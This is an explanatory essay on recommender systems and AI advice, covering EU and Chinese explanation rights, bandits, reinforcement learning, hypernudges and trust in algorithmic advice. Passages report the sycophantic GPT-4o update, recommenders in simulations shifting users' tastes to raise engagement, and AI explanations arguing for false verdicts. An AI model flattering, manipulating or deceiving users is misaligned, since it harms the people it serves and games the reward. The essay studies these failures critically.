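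The inquiry had taken two years, according to Goodwin's *EC Issues First Non-Compliance Fine Under the DSA* (2025). X then had 60 working days to say what it would do about the checkmarks and 90 to fix the other two breaches, which took the process into spring 2026. The European Audiovisual Observatory adds that the Commission would then have another month to make its final decision. None of the three breaches was a failure to explain the feed. The ranking code X published in 2026 does not resolve the complaint about researchers, because studying the feed's effects requires records of posts and who saw them.

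Official data can also be incomplete. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) compares what test accounts saw on TikTok and Instagram around two elections with what the platforms' official research tools returned later. The researchers requested the data months after the accounts had seen the posts. By then, users had deleted some posts or made them private, and the platforms had removed others. Someone studying harmful content might therefore miss the worst examples.

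### The right to an explanation

People have stronger rights when software makes an important decision about them. The GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan. Where such decisions are allowed, Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The European Court of Justice clarified this right in two cases about credit scores.

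The first, case C-634/21, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates a score, but a bank decides whether to lend. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation, and the bank does not know how the agency calculated the score. In December 2023, the court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it, as quoted by the law firm Arthur Cox. The agency must then give the applicant the explanation.

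The second, case C-203/22, began when a mobile operator refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The agency told her little more than that it had weighted certain data about her equally, and the score it disclosed suggested very good credit. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she should receive the formula, her values for each factor, and a list of other people's scores to check them against.

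In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that the woman whose data the company had processed had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to it. A complex formula would not meet this requirement, nor would a detailed description of every step, because most people could not use either to challenge the result. The company could not use the complexity of its calculations as an excuse for not explaining them. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far changes in her data would have led to a different result.

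A company can do this even if nobody understands its model, by running the model again with altered inputs, as in the earlier loan example. This makes the judgment practical for neural networks, but it also weakens the requirement to explain principles. An applicant could be told truthfully, "With two more years at your address, you would have passed," without learning why time at an address affects the result.

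The company also has to choose which changes to report. A model with just ten yes-or-no inputs allows 1,023 different changes to a person's record. The company could report harmless changes, such as a longer stay at the same address, and leave out that the applicant would have passed if she had been a man. An applicant who suspects this needs someone to check the model itself.

Trade secrets do not rule out such a check. Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal a business secret, and the Court of Justice found this incompatible with the GDPR. A company that wants to protect a secret must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much the applicant can see. This deals with secrecy better than full publication or outright refusal, but it does not make the model easier to understand.

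Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that the GDPR right does not, since it also applies when a person makes the final decision using the output of a high-risk system. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and access to welfare benefits, but not ordinary social-media feeds. Someone significantly harmed by such a decision can ask the organisation that uses the system, such as an employer, to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. That organisation may know even less about the model than the company that built it.

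The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. An amending law, the Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for uses like these, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so a lawyer might argue that its date has not moved. But the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are in the same chapter as the postponed duties, so the right in Article 86 will probably be of little practical use before 2 December 2027.

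### China's rules

China has regulated recommendation algorithms directly since March 2022. Companies must tell users that they use such algorithms and publish the basic principles, purposes and main workings. Users can switch off personalised recommendations and choose or delete the tags that a service uses to describe them. If an algorithm has a major effect on someone's interests, the company must give an explanation.

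These rights resemble European ones, but the state has a much larger role. Companies whose services can influence public opinion or mobilise people must register their algorithms with the authorities and submit a self-assessment. The same rules require them to promote mainstream values and to avoid algorithms that encourage addiction or excessive spending. Outside researchers have no general right to data like the one in the DSA.

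The right to delete tags works best when a system stores interests as tags. If the system also represents a user as an embedding, a list of numbers learned from their behaviour, deleting the "football" tag may leave years of watching matches reflected in those numbers, with no single number the company can erase to remove the interest.

### When the operator has no reason to give

All these laws allow an operator to give a truthful answer without being able to explain its model.

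| Right | What the operator can still provide | What may remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 27 | The objective, the main inputs and the weights people chose | Why the model expected this user to react to this post |
| DSA, Article 38 | A feed without profiling | How the personalised feed works |
| DSA, Article 40 | Data for measuring what the system does | The steps inside the model |
| GDPR, Article 15 | The personal data used, and changes that would alter the result | Why the model gives those data that effect |
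| AI Act, Article 86 | How staff used the output and what else they considered | Why the system produced that output |
| China's 2022 rules | A general description, an off switch and a list of tags | What the model has learned apart from the tags |

The woman with the phone has few of these rights, because her walking app is not a large social platform and a suggestion to walk home affects her far less than being refused a loan would. In the EU she could demand a copy of her data, but she might get only a long list of step counts and times.

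She could also run a small audit by tossing a coin each day to decide whether to take a walk after lunch, then noting whether the message came at six. If it came on most of the days she stayed at her desk and on few of the days she walked, she would have good evidence that sitting still makes the message more likely. She would have to repeat the audit after the next update.

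## How does an optimised system change behaviour without anyone deciding how?

Perhaps nobody decided that the woman should get her message at six. The engineers may have given the app a set of messages, a choice of times and a goal, such as more steps per day, then let the software work out which messages, sent at which times, raised the step count.

Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, consider software whose reward depends on what its user does, such as clicking a link, buying a product or taking exercise. Video recommenders, advertising networks and fitness trackers can fit this description. The software gets more reward if it can steer the user towards those actions, whether or not the user benefits.

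### The loop

The walking app could work like this:

1. It records the woman's steps, the time of day and what she did after earlier messages.
2. Its model predicts how she would react to each message it could send now, and to no message at all.
3. It picks the option with the highest expected reward.
4. It observes whether she walks, ignores the message or deletes the app.
5. It updates the model's parameters to fit what she did, and starts again.

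For the third step, Burr and colleagues use a standard formula from decision theory:

expected reward = Σ P(outcome | action, situation) × U(outcome)

Here *P* is the probability of an outcome and *U* is its value. Suppose the designers give a walk a value of 1 and deleting the app a value of −20. The model estimates that a message now has a 0.30 chance of producing a walk and a 0.01 chance of making the woman delete the app, so its expected reward is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. Without a message, she has a 0.05 chance of walking and almost no chance of deleting the app, so the expected reward is 0.05. The app therefore sends the message. If the estimated chance of her deleting the app rose to 0.02, the message's expected reward would fall to −0.10 and the app would send nothing.

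In this design, as in X's feed, people choose the values and the software learns the probabilities from data. The software combines the two to choose six o'clock, so nobody has to discuss that choice. The calculation also leaves out anything that has no assigned value. If the messages make the woman feel guilty but she keeps walking and keeps the app, her guilt doesn't change the expected reward.

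### Finding out what works but not why

Engineers can improve such a system with A/B tests. Burr and colleagues mention that Google used these tests to choose between 41 shades of blue for its links. Google could adopt whichever shade did best without any theory of why people preferred it.

People are assigned to versions at random, so a large enough difference in results shows that the version caused it, but not how. A message might get people walking by reminding them of a plan or by frightening them about their hearts, and the step count would look the same. Burr and colleagues point out that a recommender can raise its score by offering a rewarding video, or by using social pressure or clickbait. If the reward counts only clicks, it doesn't favour the rewarding video over the other two.

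An A/B test also keeps sending people the worse version until the test ends. A bandit algorithm, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, sends more users to whichever version is doing better as results come in, but still tries the alternatives now and then. Suppose 30% of people walk after message A and 36% after message B. A test that sends each message to 5,000 people produces about 1,500 + 1,800 = 3,300 walks. A simple bandit might send each message to 500 people, then send the leading message to 90% of the remaining 9,000 and the other message to 10%. If B leads after the first stage, the bandit produces about 3,516 walks. If A leads at first by luck, the software can still switch to B because it keeps testing both messages.

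A contextual bandit learns which message works best for which people in which circumstances. Shmueli and Tafti cite work on LinkedIn's use of bandits to place advertisements and Yahoo!'s use of contextual bandits to recommend news.

Reinforcement learning also accounts for how an action now affects later rewards. It uses trial and error to search for a policy, a rule that selects an action in each situation, that yields the highest total reward over time. For example, hourly messages might produce the most walks today but lead the woman to mute the app by Friday. Reinforcement learning could detect this effect, which a bandit that scored each message by the next hour's steps would miss.

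Shmueli and Tafti think reinforcement learning suits platforms because they have so many possible interventions. With 20 wordings, 48 half-hour slots and 7 days of the week, the walking app already has 6,720 combinations. Testing each on 2,000 people would take over 13 million users. A learning algorithm can concentrate on the promising combinations instead. Shmueli and Tafti's examples of its use include Facebook's push notifications and recommendations on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube.

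### From nudges to hypernudges

Jesse and Jannach (2020), in *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems*, found 87 nudging mechanisms in the research literature and argue that recommendations are nudges. A recommender that shows ten films out of thousands hides the rest, and the order of the ten makes some easier to choose than others. They also note that no way of presenting options is entirely neutral, since something has to come first. So the fact that a feed's order influences people is not enough reason to complain about it.

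The legal scholar Karen Yeung introduced the term hypernudge in 2017 for a nudge that is personalised and continually updated using data about the person being nudged. A canteen manager who moves the fruit to eye level makes one fixed change for everybody. A hypernudging canteen would rearrange the shelves for each customer, record what she took and adjust the arrangement before her next visit.

Customers in an ordinary canteen can all see where the fruit is. When software shows each customer different shelves, its influence is harder to notice and discuss, because nobody can learn much about their own shelves by looking at a friend's. The manager may not know what any particular customer saw, let alone why the software arranged it that way.

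Thaler and Sunstein meant nudges to help people make better decisions. Jesse and Jannach observe that, on a strict reading, this excludes the tricks that airline websites use to sell optional extras. Hypernudges may not fit the definition either, because the software improves whatever its designers measure. A walking app optimised for step count may serve its user fairly well. If the company instead optimises it for the time she spends looking at the app, the same software could learn to discourage her from walking.

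### Making a forecast come true

Some companies sell predictions of what their users will do. They can make these predictions more accurate by improving the forecast or by influencing users' behaviour to bring it closer to the forecast. Shmueli and Tafti set out the difference mathematically.

They start from the usual breakdown of a model's expected squared error for users with the same recorded data, *x*:

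expected error = σ² + bias² + variance

The noise, σ², is the part of people's behaviour that varies unpredictably. The bias is the true average behaviour of such users minus the model's average forecast. The variance measures how much the forecast would change if the developers trained the model on a different sample.

This breakdown assumes that the company leaves the behaviour alone. To drop that assumption, Shmueli and Tafti borrow a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. They write do(*B*) when the platform deliberately sets its own behaviour *B*, for example by sending extra notifications. The outcome is now *y* | do(*B*), *x*, meaning what users with data *x* do when the platform acts in this way, and the expected error becomes

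expected error under do(*B*) = σ̃² + (effect + bias)² + variance

where the effect is the average change in behaviour that the platform causes, and σ̃² is the noise that remains.

Suppose a model forecasts that a user will open an app 10 times a week, but he would open it 6 times if left alone. For simplicity, assume the noise and variance are zero. The platform then sends notifications that lead him to open it 9 times.

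| | Left alone | With notifications |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 10 | 10 |
| Actual sessions | 6 | 9 |
| Bias of the model | −4 | −4 |
| Effect of the notifications | 0 | +3 |
| Squared error | (−4)² = 16 | (3 − 4)² = 1 |

The error falls from 16 to 1, but the model has not improved. It still overestimates how many sessions the user would do by himself. Any push of less than 8 sessions would reduce the error, and a push of 4 would remove it. A push of 8 would take him to 14 sessions and bring the error back to 16.

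Notifications can also reduce the noise in the user's behaviour. If his sessions vary from week to week, the platform can send more notifications in quiet weeks and fewer in busy ones. His behaviour then becomes more regular, which makes any forecast near his average more accurate.

Shmueli and Tafti illustrate the danger with an invented case. A ride-hailing or social-media platform wants to sell risk scores for drivers to an insurer, which treats using the app at the wheel as a sign of risk. The platform predicts each driver's usage for the following week. It then adjusts its notifications so that the drivers it rated as risky use the app more while driving. At the end of the week, the forecasts look accurate and the insurer buys the scores. The platform has made some drivers more dangerous, which is the opposite of what the insurer wants. Once the notifications stop, the forecasts will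 be as poor as before.

The insurer would struggle to find this out. It can't calculate the original error from the improved one unless it also knows what the notifications did. An ordinary A/B test of its own probably wouldn't help either, because random assignment would put similar numbers of affected drivers in both groups.

A system can push people's behaviour towards its forecasts without anyone intending it. Reinforcement learning would do this if engineers fixed the forecasts in advance and then rewarded the system for keeping the gap between forecast and behaviour small. Companies may also have a motive to make forecasts come true. Shmueli and Tafti quote the law professor Frank Pasquale on a Facebook service that predicted customers' loyalty: "once they've made this prediction, they have a financial interest in making it true."

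But Shmueli and Tafti show only that the strategy is possible and that platforms could gain from it. They say that they offer no new evidence about what platforms do, and they do not document a company using the strategy. Their argument does not support their claim that it is "likely to occur". A platform that earns money from attention usually wants more sessions, whatever the forecast. A platform that wanted accurate forecasts would sometimes have to discourage use, for example by reducing a user's sessions from 6 to the forecast 3. Evidence of a platform doing this would support their claim much more strongly than evidence that notifications increase use.

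### Changing what people want

A platform can gain from changing its users even if it doesn't sell forecasts. Suppose a woman watches gardening videos for 5 minutes a day. If the recommender offers her a true-crime series instead, she watches for 2 minutes on the first day and one minute more each day until she reaches 8, where she stays. Over ten days, she would watch 50 minutes of gardening or 59 minutes of true crime. A system that maximises today's viewing will keep offering her gardening, while one that maximises the ten-day total will make her a true-crime fan, even though its designers never specified anything about her tastes.

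*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that rewarding the software only for immediate results, the simple safeguard this difference seems to suggest, can fail. In the paper's experiment, a learning program plays a game in which it repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating loses it half a point now and gains it a whole point in the next round. A program that maximises only its current score should therefore never cooperate, and programs trained in a standard way almost never did.

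The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each copy still learned only from its immediate reward. But copies that happened to cooperate collected more points, so they tended to survive, and large populations often ended up cooperating. In another version, a standard learning method without this selection went wrong in three runs out of five, and cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. The researchers had not changed the reward in either case.

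Krueger and colleagues next simulated a news recommender that aims to predict clicks. It can predict them better by learning what users like, or by changing which users it has and what they like. In the simulation, seeing an article on a topic always increases interest in that topic, and users who dislike the top article use the service less. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time. They tried moving programs between separate groups of users, so that no program would benefit from the changes it caused. This worked in the simple games but not in the news simulation.

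Companies also select between versions of their software. If a platform runs several versions of a feed for a month and keeps the one with the most engagement, it may favour a version that changed its users, even if each version ranks posts only by immediate reactions. The experiments don't test this directly, but the selection works in a similar way.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared short-sighted and long-term recommenders in another simulation. Each simulated user's taste is a direction on a circle, and the user values an item more if it points in a similar direction. Users tend to drift towards tastes they expect the recommender to satisfy. The researchers made users' choices less random in two parts of the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting their tastes there.

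They gave the items that users chose three scores, one based on the users' tastes at the time, one on their original tastes, and one on the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term (reinforcement learning) | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
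| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement, but what users ended up choosing had slightly negative value when judged by their original tastes. The short-sighted recommender also changed users' tastes, though less. Carroll and colleagues describe the engagement lost to the penalty as slight, but it is about 30%, which a company that depends on engagement might not accept. Tastes formed by random recommendations are also a debatable standard, and the researchers offer them only as a rough stand-in for how people would change without a recommender.

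All of these results come from simulations. Krueger and colleagues built the changes in users' interests into theirs, and Carroll and colleagues chose a set-up that rewards manipulation. The results therefore show what optimisation can do if users' tastes respond in the assumed ways. Measuring how much real people's tastes respond requires experiments on people.

### Uber's offers to drivers

Uber used to pay British drivers by the time and distance of each trip, after taking a fixed share of the fare, at first 20% and later 25%. In early 2023, it introduced dynamic pricing in London, and by that summer the system covered the whole UK. The passenger's price and the driver's pay now vary separately, depending on location, time, the chance of a cancellation, and other factors that Uber does not disclose. In 2024, Uber's chief executive told investors that the company was focusing on matching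 trips to drivers, partly "based on behavioral patterns that they're showing us".

Dynamic pay can involve the same loop, though it is not nudging in the usual sense because pay is an economic incentive. The software makes an offer, the driver accepts or refuses, and the response can inform later offers. The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, describes dynamic pay as "continually probing what rates workers will accept".

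*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) examined the results using data that 258 drivers had obtained from Uber under data-protection law, covering over 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Uber's average share of the fare was still 25% after the change, as the company maintains, but its median share rose to 29%. Uber took more than half the fare on some trips, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid.

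Uber's average share per trip can stay the same while the total it keeps rises substantially, because it now tends to take a bigger share of expensive trips. Suppose one passenger pays £10 and another pays £40. At a fixed 25%, Uber keeps £12.50 of the £50. If it takes 10% of the first fare and 40% of the second, its average share per trip is still 25%, but it keeps £1 and £16, or £17 in total. Binns and colleagues found that what Uber kept per hour of driving, before its other costs, rose from £8.47 in the period from January 2020 to February 2022 to £11.70 after the change. General inflation may account for part of this rise.

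Drivers' average pay per hour, counting time spent waiting for trips, fell from £22.20 in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after, adjusted for inflation. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour and 21 earned more.

Binns and colleagues also tested how well models trained on past trips could predict pay from over 60 facts about each trip. They scored the models by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips, but a model trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 trips. They conclude that the change made drivers' accumulated knowledge much less useful. They may be right, but a model trained on 2017 trips still scored 0.79 on 2023 trips, so something unusual about the 2022 data may explain part of the drop.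 Models trained on 2023 trips predicted 2024 pay well, which suggests drivers could gradually learn the new patterns.

In the meantime, drivers have to guess. One said that after a quiet spell he had wondered whether the app was ignoring him because he had just rejected two jobs, and decided "I'd better accept whether it suits me or not". His belief that Uber's software might penalise refusals was enough to change what he did, whether or not it does.

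Binns and colleagues say that their study cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay, waiting time or predictability. The number of drivers, passenger demand and traffic may also have changed. The participants had joined a scheme run by a gig workers' campaign group, so they may have had more complaints than most of Uber's roughly 100,000 UK drivers. According to the trade publication TaxiPoint, Uber replied, "We do not recognise the figures in this report". The study gives good evidence of how Uber divided these drivers' fares, but weaker evidence of why their hourly pay fell. It does not show that the software learned each driver's lowest acceptable price.

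### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Training on users' reactions can change how a chatbot talks as well as which posts a feed shows. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

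Nobody had told the model to flatter people. OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals rate them on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

The result depends on how the signals are weighted, as it does with likes and replies in X's feed. Suppose a frank opinion of a bad business plan scores 0.2 higher than a flattering one on the existing signals, but 0.4 lower on the new signal. The flattering opinion scores higher overall once the new signal's weight passes 0.5, though nobody may have chosen that weight with flattery in mind.

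These numbers are invented, but OpenAI's explanation is similar. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers. OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and has not published an experiment that separates the effects of the changes. Fortune (2025) also reports that a hacker claims to have found differences in the model's standing instructions that could have contributed.

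Before its release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but didn't specifically identify sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

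The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it partly measured success by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions that OpenAI had added to the training. If people like flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and the test. Testing with more users would have made the result more precise, but no better as a guide to whether the advice was good.

Sycophancy was already against OpenAI's published guidelines for its models. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune he was concerned that the company had released a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases, and to block a release over worrying behaviour even when A/B tests look good. It accepts that its tests won't catch every problem.

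## Do people follow recommendations they cannot explain?

The woman with the phone can see that the message at six is advice, and she can ignore it. Someone reading a feed or a page of reviews may not realise that software selected what appears there, and so may never consider whether to accept the selection.

### Knowing that the software is there

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois. They asked each user to imagine that a friend had shared a public story, and whether it would appear in the user's own feed. Of the 40, 25 (62.5%) did not know that Facebook filtered the feed. These users thought they missed stories because they scrolled too fast or visited too rarely.

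The researchers then showed participants everything their friends had posted alongside the posts that had reached their feed. Those who had not known about the filter were surprised and angry at first. Participants had often blamed their friends for missing stories, thinking the friends had chosen to leave them out. By the end of the session, most were satisfied with what their feeds contained. Two to six months later, most told the researchers they were about as satisfied as before the study, but they used Facebook more actively and felt more in control of it. They had learned what the filter removed but not why, so their feeling of control may have been partly mistaken.

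People reacted worse to a hidden filter on Yelp, a review site for local businesses. Yelp's software moves reviews that it rates as unreliable to a separate page. A writer who is logged in still sees her review in its normal place, so she has to log out to find out that it has been moved. *User Attitudes towards Algorithmic Opacity and Transparency in Online Reviewing Platforms* (Eslami, Vaccaro and colleagues, 2019) draws on an analysis of 458 forum posts by 242 Yelp users and interviews with 15 other people, only three of whom knew about the filter.

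People were almost evenly split on Yelp's review filter, with 33 objecting to it and 32 defending it. Four people defended keeping its workings secret, since fraudsters could use the details to get fake reviews through. But 24 people objected to Yelp hiding the filter's existence, and nobody defended that.

After learning about the filter, six of the interviewees said they would write their reviews differently, for example by making them longer or adding photos. They were guessing at what would get a review past the filter, because Yelp had not told them. Seven said they would use Yelp less or stop using it. The study did not check whether any of them followed through.

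More people now know that such software exists. In the *Adults' Media Use and Attitudes Report* (2025) from Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, 85% of internet users said in 2024 that they were aware of algorithms tailoring what they see online, up from 81% in 2023. This doesn't show how far awareness has risen since the Facebook interviews, which involved few people and a harder question. Recognising the effects of algorithms on a page is also harder than saying yes to a survey question about them. When Ofcom showed people a Google search for walking boots, only 51% of search-engine users said that the top four links, marked "sponsored", were there solely because someone had paid.

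People who have heard of algorithms are not always better at spotting paid placement. Only 78% of internet users over 65 had heard of algorithms that tailor content, but 59% of over-65s passed the walking-boots test, compared with 37% of those aged 16 to 24. A 2025 survey of 3,351 people in five EU countries, which the Lisbon Council summarises, found that 42% did not notice algorithms shaping their feeds.

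### Before and after a mistake

When people know that advice comes from software, their willingness to take it depends partly on whether they have seen it go wrong. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) showed this in *Algorithm Aversion*. In several of their five experiments, participants used the students' applications to predict how well MBA students would do. Some participants first saw a statistical model's performance at this task, some a human's, some both and some neither. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's future forecasts or on a human's, often their own.

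The model was more accurate than the humans but still made many mistakes. Participants who had seen its forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake. This cost them money. If a model is wrong by 10 points on average and a person by 12, an error of 10 points is a poor reason to switch to the person.

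Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) seem to find the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation*. In one of their experiments, participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received a piece of advice and then guessed again. Everyone got the same advice, but some believed that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. The researchers measured how far each participant moved towards it:

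weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

A score of 0 means that the participant ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it completely. The average was 0.45 when participants thought the advice came from an algorithm, and 0.30 when they thought the same advice came from people. So someone who first guessed 150 pounds and was advised 170 would typically move to 159 in the first case and 156 in the second. Participants also preferred algorithmic advice when they forecast how popular songs would be and how attractive one person would find another.

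These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and Dietvorst and colleagues' participants were also more willing to use the model if they had not seen it perform. Logg and colleagues mainly compared an algorithm with other people, while many of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had to choose between a model and their own judgment. When Logg and colleagues gave participants a choice between an algorithm and their own judgment, the preference for algorithms weakened. They also found that national-security professionals, who make forecasts for a living, gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

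Logg and colleagues' participants followed the algorithm despite knowing almost nothing about how it worked. This may be the more common response to everyday recommendations, because few of them fail as visibly as a forecast does. If the woman walks home, she will never find out whether she would have had a better evening on the bus. She is unlikely to turn against the app because of its mistakes if she can't tell which messages were mistakes.

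In a later paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst and colleagues found that participants were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

### Advice from chatbots

A chatbot gives advice in sentences and usually adds reasons, which makes it seem more like a friend than a forecasting model. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites research by Luettgau and colleagues (2025) in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on matters such as health, careers and relationships. Such reports may exaggerate the chatbot's influence, since someone already planning to change jobs could truthfully say she followed its advice to do so.

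Knowing that a machine wrote the advice doesn't seem to put people off. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) compared chatbots' and people's answers to online requests for advice about well-being. Readers found it easier to tell that the chatbots' answers came from an AI, but still preferred them. However, a reader can prefer an answer without doing what it recommends.

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, tried to separate agreement with a chatbot's advice from agreement with its reasons. Their 121 participants filled in a questionnaire about their values, then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday or stay at home to prepare for a work presentation. Three chatbots replied to each dilemma. For someone who cared more about friends than about achievement, they might have argued as follows:

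- One recommended the party because friends matter, which matched both the decision and the reason that her values favoured.
- Another recommended the party because it would help her career, which matched only the decision.
- The third recommended staying at home for the sake of her friends, which matched only the reason.

When participants chose which chatbot they would rather ask, they picked the third type 40% of the time, the one that matched on both counts about 31%, and the one that matched only the decision about 29%. Perhaps people who want advice would like to hear what someone else might decide based on their values.

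However, the researchers inferred each "matching" decision from the questionnaire, not from what the participant would actually have done. A man who values his family may want a promotion because the money would help his children. The researchers could have counted advice to take the promotion as contrary to his values, even though he agreed with it. Some of the 40% may therefore have chosen advice whose conclusion they liked.

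The preference weakened when participants imagined using the same chatbots for new tasks. They also became more cautious as the chatbot's role grew. They chose no chatbot 12% of the time when the task was to consult one, and 38% of the time when it would act on their behalf. The choices were hypothetical, so the study shows whom people would like to ask, but not whether they would follow the advice.

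### Do explanations make people more careful?

Ideally, an explanation would help people accept good advice and reject bad advice. An explanation that only makes advice more convincing will increase over-reliance, which is researchers' term for accepting wrong advice, but it may still improve people's decisions overall.

Suppose someone answers 100 yes-or-no questions with help from an adviser. Whenever she rejects wrong advice, she gets the answer right. The table shows how many answers she would get right if the adviser were right 80% or 50% of the time.

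| What she accepts | Adviser right 80% of the time | Adviser right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations: 80% of right advice, 50% of wrong advice | 74 | 65 |
| With persuasive explanations: 90% of right, 70% of wrong | 78 | 60 |
| With explanations she can check: 90% of right, 30% of wrong | 86 | 80 |
| Everything | 80 | 50 |

With the better adviser, persuasive explanations raise her score from 74 to 78, but they also raise the number of wrong answers she accepts from 10 to 14. She would score even higher by accepting every answer. With the worse adviser, the same explanations make her less accurate. She scores higher than both advisers only with explanations she can check.

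In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues asked people to judge whether reviews were positive or negative, or to answer questions from the entrance test for American law schools, with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. People who had the AI's advice did better than either people or the AI alone. Adding explanations brought no further improvement, but it made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

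This might have happened because the explanations came after the fact, and people might do better if they could read the model itself. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested this in a series of experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple model. The model used either two inputs or eight. Some participants saw a formula with the weight of each input, and others saw the same predictions from a black box.

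Participants who saw the two-input formula were best at predicting the model's output, so they understood it better, but they followed its predictions no more closely than other participants did. The formula also made people worse at noticing large mistakes, such as when the model greatly overvalued an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspect that the extra numbers overloaded people and distracted them from the apartment's unusual features.

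This complicates the case for readable models. A rule list or short formula still helps someone with time to study it, such as a defendant's lawyer or an engineer looking for faults, but it may do little for someone who has to make a dozen estimates in a row.

Language models can also write persuasive explanations for things that are false. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had people judge whether news headlines were true, then showed them an AI's verdict, with or without an explanation. Some explanations were honest, and others argued for the wrong verdict. The deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more often than the honest ones did. Part of this difference may arise because people who already judge a headline correctly have no need to change their minds when an honest AI agrees with them. Deceptive explanations also misled people more than wrong verdicts given without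 an explanation.

People can notice when a conclusion doesn't follow from the reasons given. In the same research, explanations that did not logically support the verdict were less convincing. Similarly, *Tailored to you* cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues (2026) in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with a bad justification. But people have much more trouble noticing when a sensible-sounding reason is untrue, or when it had nothing to do with how the system reached its answer.

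### When explanations do help

In other experiments, explanations have reduced over-reliance. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 731 participants. Participants had to find the right exit from a maze, and an AI suggested one. In some conditions, the AI also highlighted its route. Tracing a route through a hard maze from scratch takes a lot of effort, so people are tempted to trust the AI. With the route highlighted, they only have to check whether it passes through a wall. Highlighting reduced over-reliance in the hard mazes. It made little difference in easy ones, where people could check the answer without help.

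Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this by arguing that people check advice when what they stand to gain is worth the effort. Larger rewards for correct answers also reduced over-reliance, but explanations that took as much work to understand as the maze took to solve did not help much.

The highlighted route differs from most explanations because it lets people test the answer. A list of the words that led an AI to call a review positive gives the reader some information about the AI, but the reader still has to decide whether the review is positive. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that explanations help people make better decisions only to the extent that they help them verify the AI's answer. This seems broadly right for decisions with a correct answer. It is less useful in the case of the woman with the phone, because she can't check a suggestion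 to walk home the way people can check a route for walls.

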